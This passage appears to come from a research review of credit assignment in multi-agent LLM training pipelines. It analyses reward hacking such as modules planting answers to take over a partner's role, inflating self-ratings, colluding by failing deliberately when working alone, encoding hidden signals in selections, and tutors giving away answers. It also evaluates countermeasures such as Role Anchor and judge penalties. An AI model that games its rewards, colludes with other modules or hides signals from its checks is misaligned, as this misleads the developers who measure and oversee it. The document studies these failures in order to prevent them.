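Malenfant's game also shows why a developer shouldn't reward activity just because it looks helpful. When queries were free, Claude Fable 5 made them 55.6% of the time, yet its teams never succeeded. A bonus for querying would have rewarded all those queries. Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, creates pairs of cases with the same visible text but different hidden facts. It replays each case with and without the query, and credits the query only for the improvement it causes, minus its cost. A prompt that relies on a pattern in the visible text must fail on one case of each pair. In tests with five models, agents kept asking under all three versions of the pattern, although the open-weight models often failed to use the warnings they received.

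### Responding to a share of the credit

A model that knows how the credit works could respond to it without any training. Malenfant tested this by telling agents what share $\alpha$ of a team reward of 1 they would receive. A query cost $k$ and meant giving up a separate reward of 0.35, and scripted partners ensured that it would lead to success. Querying therefore paid off for the agent only if

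$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

With a cost of 0.10, the agent needed at least 45% of the credit to make the query worthwhile for itself, but the team gained from the query regardless of the agent's share.

Three models switched very close to this boundary, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when it would lose 0.05 by querying and always did when it would gain 0.05. Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still queried in 97.9% of the cases where querying left it worse off. The agents were responding to their incentives, not manipulating how their contribution was measured. But a model that calculates this precisely could probably also work out that failing when it works alone would make its partner look better.

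### Inflating ratings

When modules rate each other, the simplest trick is to inflate a rating. Under SEPO, ratings only slightly adjust a score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, self-ratings and peer ratings count equally, and both modules normally give 0.5 to everyone. In one of four attempts, the Thinker gives itself 1 and the Solver 0, which raises its share of the credit from 50% to 75%. With SEPO's default settings, the Thinker's score is then 0.05 higher than in its other attempts if the answer is right and 0.05 lower if it is wrong, because a larger share also means more of the blame.

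That is small next to the gap of 2 between a right and a wrong answer. But if all four attempts are right, they differ only in their ratings, and GRPO's rescaling would give the inflated attempt the same advantage as if it alone had succeeded. If training also updates the text of the ratings, the Thinker would learn to claim credit on easy problems and avoid blame on hard ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings "can be noisy or exploitable", but they don't test whether training inflates them.

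Some inflation exists before any such training. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 language models answer 420 questions and rate all the answers without seeing who wrote them. Most rated their own answers higher than their peers rated them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, peer ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for self-ratings. The models had nothing to gain from inflating their scores, so the result shows bias rather than strategy.

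The bias is not universal. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) asked each agent in a pair how much of a good or bad outcome was due to it. The more cautious agent claimed 43.4% of the credit and accepted 43.0% of the blame, while the agent taking more risk accepted somewhat less blame than credit. Among human pairs, the cautious partner claimed 46.9% of the credit but accepted only 30.0% of the blame.

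Agents that negotiate over rewards exaggerate their contributions. In one software project that Hua and colleagues simulated, the programmer asked for 40% of the reward, arguing, "Without me, no app exists", and the chief executive asked for 20%. After the others objected, the programmer and chief executive settled for 35% and 5%, both within the range of the output-based benchmark. The chief product officer asked for 25% and got 20%, above the benchmark's maximum of 16.3%. Bargaining corrected most of the exaggeration in this project, but if two modules always praised each other, neither would object to the other's claims. A safer design leaves out self-ratings, as Margalit and colleagues do in their rankings, and uses a frozen judge from outside the team.

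### Credits that add up can reward the wrong choice

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes a problem that requires no deception. It considers a creator who can reach a result by several routes, some of which rely on other people's work. In a pipeline, the creator might be a planner that can pass questions to a search tool that gets 90% right without help, or answer them alone and get 30% right. If the program computes Shapley credit for the route the planner took, the planner earns 0 for using the tool and 0.3 for answering alone. The credit rule itself therefore produces role absorption, even though the absorption lowers the pipeline's score.

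They prove that this conflict affects a whole class of rules. No rule can always steer the creator to the best route if its credits add up to the total value, members who contribute nothing get nothing, and overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit. Under such a rule, the route that earns the creator the most credit can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible value. Dropping the condition on overlaps solves the problem. Their example of a rule that works divides the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route, which is essentially a shared reward.

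A difference reward can avoid rewarding role absorption because its credits don't have to add up, but this works only with a suitable default for the missing module. If the default removes the planner but keeps the route it chose, the tool still succeeds and the planner's credit is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If removing the planner always means no answer, the planner earns 0.9 for using the tool and 0.3 for the other route, so it does best by using the tool.

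### The comparison with auctions

Economists use a similar subtraction to make honesty pay. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, participants report how much they value each option, and the option with the highest total wins. Under the Clarke pivot rule, each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Let $W(N)$ be the total value of the winning option, and $W(N \setminus \{i\})$ the best total the others could have reached without participant $i$. After the payment, the participant is left with

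$$W(N) - W(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is a difference reward with absence as the default. A participant can't change the second term, so it does best by making the first as large as possible. Reporting its true values achieves this, whatever the others report.

The guarantee covers one participant at a time. Suppose A and B each value a new bridge at 3, while C values the unspoiled view at 10. If everyone is honest, the view wins by 10 to 6. If A alone claims a value of 11, the bridge wins, but A has to pay 7 for something worth 3. If A and B both claim 11, the bridge would still win if either one were removed, so neither appears to cause any loss and neither pays. Together they gain 6, while C loses 10.

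Two modules could collude in the same way. Suppose a Thinker and a Solver answer 70% of questions correctly together, while the Solver alone gets 50% right and the Thinker alone gets 40%. The Thinker's difference reward is then 0.2 and the Solver's is 0.3. If the Solver starts failing whenever it works alone, only the Thinker's credit rises. If both fail when working alone, each earns 0.7, and their total credit rises from 0.5 to 1.4 with no improvement in the answers. It is unknown whether training would lead modules to do this. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates rings of five language-model agents that review scientific papers, but the prompt tells the members that they belong to an alliance, so this kind of setup can show how colluding agents behave but not whether collusion would arise by itself.

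The analogy with VCG also has limits even when only one module deviates. A VCG auction rewards participants for reporting their true values, while a difference reward favors whatever maximizes the team reward, which may be planting answers. The guarantee also treats the other participants as fixed, but modules keep learning from one another, so a private shorthand could become valuable.

Shared weights weaken the protection further. When one model plays both roles, the Solver can raise the Thinker's credit by failing alone, and that credit benefits the same parameters. Policy-gradient training that treats the solo scores as constants still does not directly reward failing alone, but a prompt optimizer such as GEPA can, because it judges a prompt by the score it produces. If a developer used GEPA to maximize the two modules' total credit, a shared instruction to answer only after receiving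 a partner's message could raise that total from 0.5 to 1.4. Using a frozen copy of the model and its prompt for the solo runs would prevent this, because later changes could not make the copy worse.

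## Adding the assigned role to the reward

If planting answers raises the team reward, an accurate measure of each module's effect will reward planting. The final score doesn't include which job belongs to which module, so a designer who wants to discourage planting has to add that information. In most pipelines, it is already written in each module's prompt.

### How Role Anchor uses the prompt

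Cao and colleagues' method, Role Anchor, turns the prompt into a training signal by comparing a module's predictions under a role prompt, which describes its assigned job, and a neutral prompt, which omits much of that description. For example, the reader's role prompt contains instructions to use the passages and to say when they don't support an answer, while its neutral prompt contains only an instruction to answer concisely.

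Let $h$ be the text so far, $v$ a possible next token, $s_r$ the role prompt and $s_0$ the neutral prompt. The role utility of $v$ is the log-ratio of its two probabilities:

$$u(v) = \log\frac{p(v \mid h, s_r)}{p(v \mid h, s_0)}.$$

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Adding the same constant to every token's utility would change nothing, because the probabilities still have to add up to one. Role Anchor therefore centres the utilities by subtracting their mean over a set $C$ of candidates, the five most likely tokens under the current model:

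$$\bar u(v) = u(v) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C} u(w).$$

It calculates the same quantity for a frozen copy of the module from before reinforcement learning. At each position in the text, it then averages the squared difference between the two over the candidates:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\big(\bar u(w) - \bar u_{\text{ref}}(w)\big)^2.$$

Module $i$'s penalty, $L_i$, is the average of $\ell$ over all positions. Training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_i L_i$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalties count against the team reward.

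Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and the candidates for the next token are "#1", "Nepal" and "that". Before training, the role prompt doubles the probability of "#1", cuts that of "Nepal" to a quarter and halves that of "that". The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.69, −1.39 and −0.69. Their mean is −0.46, so the centred utilities are 1.16, −0.92 and −0.23. The table compares this starting point with three ways training might change the module, listing the tokens in the same order:

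| Decomposer | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Centred utilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.16, −0.92, −0.23 | 0 |
| The role prompt no longer matters | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Both prompts now favour "Nepal" | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.29, 0.64, 0.07 | 1.16, −0.92, −0.23 | 0 |
| The role prompt works better than before | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.83, −1.76, −1.07 | 1.40 |

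When the role prompt stops mattering, the penalty is large, as intended. But when both prompts shift toward "Nepal", the penalty is zero, even though the decomposer now plants the answer 64% of the time. The uncentred utilities have all risen by 1.05, and centring removes that increase. Cao and colleagues centre the utilities because a module should be free to improve its default predictions. They prove that a penalty of zero preserves the role prompt's relative effect on the tokens. A strong enough change in the defaults can still overwhelm that effect.

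A decomposer that becomes almost perfect at avoiding answers gets nearly twice the penalty of one that forgets its role. Cao and colleagues argue that training should rarely make a role prompt much more influential than it was before. That seems wrong for a role the module initially performs badly, because the penalty keeps its performance close to where it started.

### Whether the prompt describes the role

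Role Anchor can preserve only the behavior that the role prompt already produces. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring the prompt's effect before training and redesigning the prompt if the effect is small. With the base models, the role prompt lowered the decomposer's insertion rate from 0.210 to 0.130 and raised the reader's evidence-following from 0.580 to 0.659. Both differences are fairly small, and the reader's is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The check used the reader's base model, whereas the frozen copy used in training was taken after the reader's supervised training.

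Prompts can have much larger effects. When Yang and colleagues removed the roles from their three-agent teams, the planner went from giving an answer in at most 18% of first rounds to nearly always giving one. Their role-free prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, which must explain part of the change.

The decomposer's neutral prompt still describes part of the role, since it asks for two to four sub-questions and explains the #1 notation. The role prompt mainly adds a worked example and an instruction not to write answers from the passages. Role Anchor was therefore preserving the effect of a direct ban on planting answers. A designer who had not foreseen this shortcut might have written a prompt that gave much less protection.

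### What happened to roles and accuracy

Cao and colleagues used a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 1.00 for the decomposer pipeline and 0.05 for the retrieval pipeline. These are averages over three seeds at epoch 9:

| | Final reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer pipeline: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer pipeline: insertion rate | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Retrieval pipeline: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
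| Retrieval pipeline: evidence-following | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Retrieval pipeline: accuracy with unrelated passages | 0.187 | 0.030 |

Both modules stayed close to their behaviour before reinforcement learning. The anchored reader also almost never gave the right answer from an unrelated passage, as its role requires. The training penalty did not use any of these probes, so the results are independent evidence that the method works. The extra calculations increased training time by about 20%, whereas SHARP's counterfactual checks nearly doubled it.

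The loss in accuracy is less certain. In a separate experiment on the retrieval pipeline, a penalty strength of 0.02 raised evidence-following from 0.75 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy with little further benefit. The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether anchoring the reader lowers accuracy at all, though a weak penalty may help by making the reader rely less on an unreliable memory.

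For the decomposer, stronger penalties reduced planting almost steadily. Accuracy fell at strengths between 0.10 and 0.50, then partly recovered to 0.35 at 1.00. The main experiment also used a strength of 1.00, but its accuracy was only 0.297.

### Does the lost accuracy measure absorption?

Training on the final reward alone raised the decomposer pipeline's accuracy by 0.310, while training with Role Anchor raised it by 0.057. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19 percentage points across seeds. The average gains imply 82%, presumably because the researchers calculated the percentage for each seed before averaging. They interpret the lost accuracy as measuring how much the improvement depended on violating the role.

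This assumes that the penalty blocks only role violations, but it could also block legitimate learning, since it applies to any change in how the role prompt affects the next token. For example, a decomposer might learn to write shorter sub-questions that the small solver understands better. The penalty would rise if the role prompt encouraged shorter sub-questions more than the neutral prompt did.

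The results for different penalty strengths count against the simple interpretation that the penalty removed only the benefit of planting answers. If it had, more planting should have meant a higher score, but at the middle strengths the decomposer planted more answers than at 1.00 and the pipeline scored lower. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty forces the decomposer to find a legitimate strategy, while weaker penalties don't fully commit it to one. They may be right, but then some of the accuracy lost at the weaker settings came from poor learning rather than from less planting.

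They also compared the directions of the weight updates. Without the penalty, consecutive updates to the decomposer had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). With the penalty, it was 0.07. They defined a "drift direction" as the average update during the epochs when planting spread fastest, and found that updates made with the penalty had almost no component along it. They conclude that Role Anchor redirects learning instead of suppressing it. But the drift direction includes everything the decomposer learned in those epochs, legitimate or not. We would also expect updates with no consistent direction from a module that had stopped learning anything useful.

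A more direct test would replace each planted name in the drifted decomposer's sub-questions with the matching reference, such as #1, and run the solver again. The fall in accuracy would show how much the pipeline relied on planted names, without a second training run to complicate the comparison. It might overstate that reliance if the solver had become worse at answering questions without planted names. Until someone runs this test, the 86% is better treated as a rough and probably high estimate of what planting contributed.

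Role Anchor also requires token probabilities under both prompts, a frozen reference copy, and weights that the developer can train. This rules out keyword retrievers, systems that optimize the prompt itself, and models available only through an API that doesn't provide these.

### Separate rewards for each module

Another way to add role information is to score each module's output directly. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, a 2026 paper on symbolic planning, describes a system in which an Actor translates a planning problem into a formal language and an Editor repairs the translation after a solver reports errors. Once the Editor is good at repairs, final success may no longer distinguish a good translation from a bad but repairable one, so the Actor needs a signal of its own.

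A separate reward doesn't necessarily contain information about roles, however. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, train a local reward function for each module. They run the pipeline up to a module, sample two outputs, and estimate the team reward that each leads to by running the later modules. The local reward function learns to prefer the better output, so that ideally

$$r_k(x_k, y) \geq r_k(x_k, y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \geq \mathbb{E}[R \mid y'],$$

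where $x_k$ is what module $k$ received and $y$ and $y'$ are two possible outputs. If planting succeeds 90% of the time and honest sub-questions 60%, an accurate local reward function has to rank planting higher. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximizing the local reward and maximizing the team reward give the same solution, which is exactly the problem for role absorption.

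Optimas works well for its intended purpose, improving on the best competing method by an average of 11.92% across five systems with a similar number of full runs. Its reward functions picked the output with the higher expected team reward 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a GPT-4o judge. The local rewards also reproduce quirks of the team reward. In one case, the learned reward favoured short answers, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a final metric that penalizes extra words.

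*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) introduces MAPPA, which does use the assigned roles. A language model coach scores every action from 0 to 10, based on the agent's role, what it had seen, what it did and any output from its tools. If an analyst can't find a file that the data engineer should have saved, the coach gives the engineer a lower score. A coach with suitable instructions could likewise give a planted answer a low score even when the final answer is right. The GPT-4o judge's poor result in the Optimas experiments is not strong evidence against this, because spotting a planted answer is much easier than predicting which of two outputs will lead to a better result.

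MAPPA raised accuracy on AIME competition problems by 5.0 points for one model and 17.5 for another. On data-science tasks, the success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7% (12 to 16 of 24 test runs). Each result comes from a single training run, reported at its best checkpoint, and no probe measured whether the agents stayed in their roles.

The coach also scored regression tasks (predicting a number) up to 1.8 points higher than classification tasks (predicting a category). With further training, success on classification fell back from 56.2% to its starting level of 43.8%, while success on regression stayed at 87.5%. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this difference in scoring.

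MAPPA weakens its own role information by adding later agents' scores to the credit for earlier actions. Suppose the coach gives the decomposer 8 for honest sub-questions and the solver 5 for struggling with them. If the decomposer plants answers instead, it gets 4, and the solver gets 10 for copying the correct answer. The decomposer's total is then 13 for doing its job and 14 for planting answers. A designer who uses a coach to protect roles should therefore leave later agents' scores out of the role term.

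### Withholding inputs and freezing modules

A designer can also make absorption harder by withholding the information a module needs for it. Cao and colleagues' decomposer got the answers it planted from the passages, so one option is to give the passages only to the solver. The decomposer could still plant facts it remembered, and its sub-questions might get worse without knowledge of what the passages contained. Cao and colleagues did not train this version.

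MAPPA's experiments give some idea of how much restricting agents' inputs might reduce accuracy. When each agent could see only the previous agent's output, the untrained team's accuracy on AIME fell from 49.2% to 37.5%. After training, the restricted team reached 43.3% and the unrestricted one 66.7%. This restriction was crude because it hid the original question from every agent but the first. Withholding only the passages from a decomposer could reduce accuracy much less.

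Restricting a module's output can work better than restricting its input. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3* (unrelated to Jha and colleagues' *s³*), trained a searcher that selects documents for a frozen answer-writing model. That model receives only the question and the documents, so the searcher can't add an answer of its own. The searcher was trained on 2,400 examples and averaged 58.9% on six question sets when Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers. A searcher trained on 170,000 examples averaged slightly less, at 57.8%.

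The searcher's reward is a difference reward, with ordinary retrieval as the default:

$$\text{Acc}(\text{selected documents}) - \text{Acc}(\text{ordinary retrieval}).$$

But Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions where ordinary retrieval failed, so the subtracted term was always zero. The difference reward determined which questions the searcher trained on, and the message format and the frozen partner kept the searcher in its role.

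The frozen partner is important because a selection can carry a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a selector and a predictor learn together, the selector can encode its prediction in which parts of the input it picks. Strict limits on the selection don't necessarily prevent this. In the beer-review experiment from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, training penalized selections of more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words, but the selector still used colour words as signals. Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor to work with any subset of the input, so that learning the selector's code gives it no advantage.

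Freezing the partner doesn't stop a module from absorbing the partner's role by giving it the answer in plain language. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept their student model frozen, and the tutor still learned to tell it the answers. Similarly, a frozen solver can copy an answer such as "Nepal" from a sub-question without any training. Freezing the decomposer instead would stop it from drifting, but would also stop it from learning, as with Moonshot AI's frozen subagents.

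### Combining roles with counterfactual credit

A designer could add the assigned role to counterfactual credit by choosing a default action that fits the role. As Zhang explains, different reference actions define different kinds of credit. The decomposer's default might be a set of honest sub-questions from a frozen copy of the decomposer. The difference reward would then measure how much the decomposer's actual sub-questions improve on the honest ones. But this default, like any fixed default, would not change the incentive to plant answers.

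A default made from the decomposer's own message would be worse. Let $m$ be the message and $\tilde m$ the same message with the planted names removed. The credit $R(m) - R(\tilde m)$ is the benefit of planting, so training on it would reward the decomposer only for leaving its role. The designer should instead run the solver on the cleaned message and use $R(\tilde m)$ as the reward. The gradient is then $\nabla\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde m)]$, and planting neither raises nor lowers the reward, so a decomposer that already plants answers might continue.

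To discourage planting, the designer can make the credit depend on a role-fidelity probe. Let $\psi$ be 1 if the module's output passes and 0 if it fails, and let $b$ be the score with the default in the module's place. Paying the difference reward only when the output passes gives the gradient

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[\psi(R-b)] = \nabla\mathbb{E}[\psi R] - b\,\nabla\Pr(\text{pass}).$$

In this formula, the baseline no longer drops out. The last term pushes the module toward failing the probe, because the baseline is subtracted only when the module passes. In the hypothetical pipeline, honest sub-questions score 0.5, planted answers 0.7, and the solver alone 0.2. If the team reward depends on passing, planting stops being worthwhile once the probe catches more than 29% of planted answers, but with the difference reward the probe has to catch more than 40%. The designer can avoid this by subtracting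 the baseline after applying the probe, or by giving every failure a fixed negative reward.

It is simpler to keep the credit as it is and subtract a penalty for failing:

$$\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}[R-b] - \lambda\Pr(\text{fail})\big) = \nabla\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\nabla\Pr(\text{fail}).$$

Here the baseline again drops out of the gradient, and the penalty supplies the role information. Role Anchor's penalty could replace the probability of failing. SHARP's planner term also changes the gradient, but through the planner's dependence on its workers, not a description of the planner's role.

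The next table shows how the expected reward changes when the decomposer in the hypothetical pipeline switches from honest sub-questions to planted answers. The assumptions are that the probe catches 80% of planted answers with no false alarms, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and sub-questions are as good as honest ones once planted names are removed.

| Reward | Change from planting | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
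| Difference reward with an honest default | +0.2 | None |
| Team reward from the cleaned message | 0 | Tutor, with its words hidden at the test |
| Difference reward, paid only if the probe passes | −0.2 | Tutor, with a fixed penalty for failing |
| Difference reward minus a role penalty | −0.2 | Tutor, and Role Anchor with an ordinary baseline |

### What the tutoring experiments add

The tutors provide the best evidence on probes and penalties. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the student's success rate whenever any judge rejected the conversation for giving away the answer or for being unhelpful. They also tried a strict gate, which replaced the whole reward with a fixed penalty if a judge objected:

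| Role term | Student's improvement (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Strict gate | 12.6 | 5.3% |

A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the telling and kept most of the student's improvement. The strict gate reduced the improvement almost to the untrained tutor's 11.3 points, although a version that let the tutor reason privately before speaking reached 20.5. The results vary erratically between neighbouring settings, so they don't identify a best penalty, but they are strong evidence that a role term can redirect training.

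Macina and colleagues came closest to fully combining counterfactual credit with role information. They rewarded the tutor for how much the student improved on its success rate without tutoring, which is a rescaled difference reward. They measured that rate before training, so the tutor couldn't raise its credit by making the student worse. They also hid the tutor's words during the final test and gave the tutor a fixed penalty if a judge found that it had made a factual error or handed over a solution.

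With the two judge checks added, the 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 31% of conversations, down from 61%, while the student's improvement stayed about the same (0.25 with the checks and 0.23 without). Each version was trained only once. The checks protected only the part of the job they covered. A 27-billion-parameter tutor trained the same way stopped asking the student to work independently, because that kind of teaching helps the student over several problems and each conversation covered only one.

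In both tutoring studies, only the tutor learned. No published experiment seems to combine counterfactual credit with a role term in a pipeline where several modules learn together. Li and colleagues tested CCPO on accuracy, and Cao and colleagues used an ordinary group baseline. A useful experiment would train the decomposer and solver with C3 alone, with Role Anchor alone, and with both. It would give each version the same compute and compare accuracy and planting.

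Such an experiment should also keep at least one probe out of the reward. If training penalizes sub-questions that name an answer, the decomposer may learn to describe the answer instead. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw something similar: tutors with a low penalty sometimes gave away fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?", instead of stating it outright.
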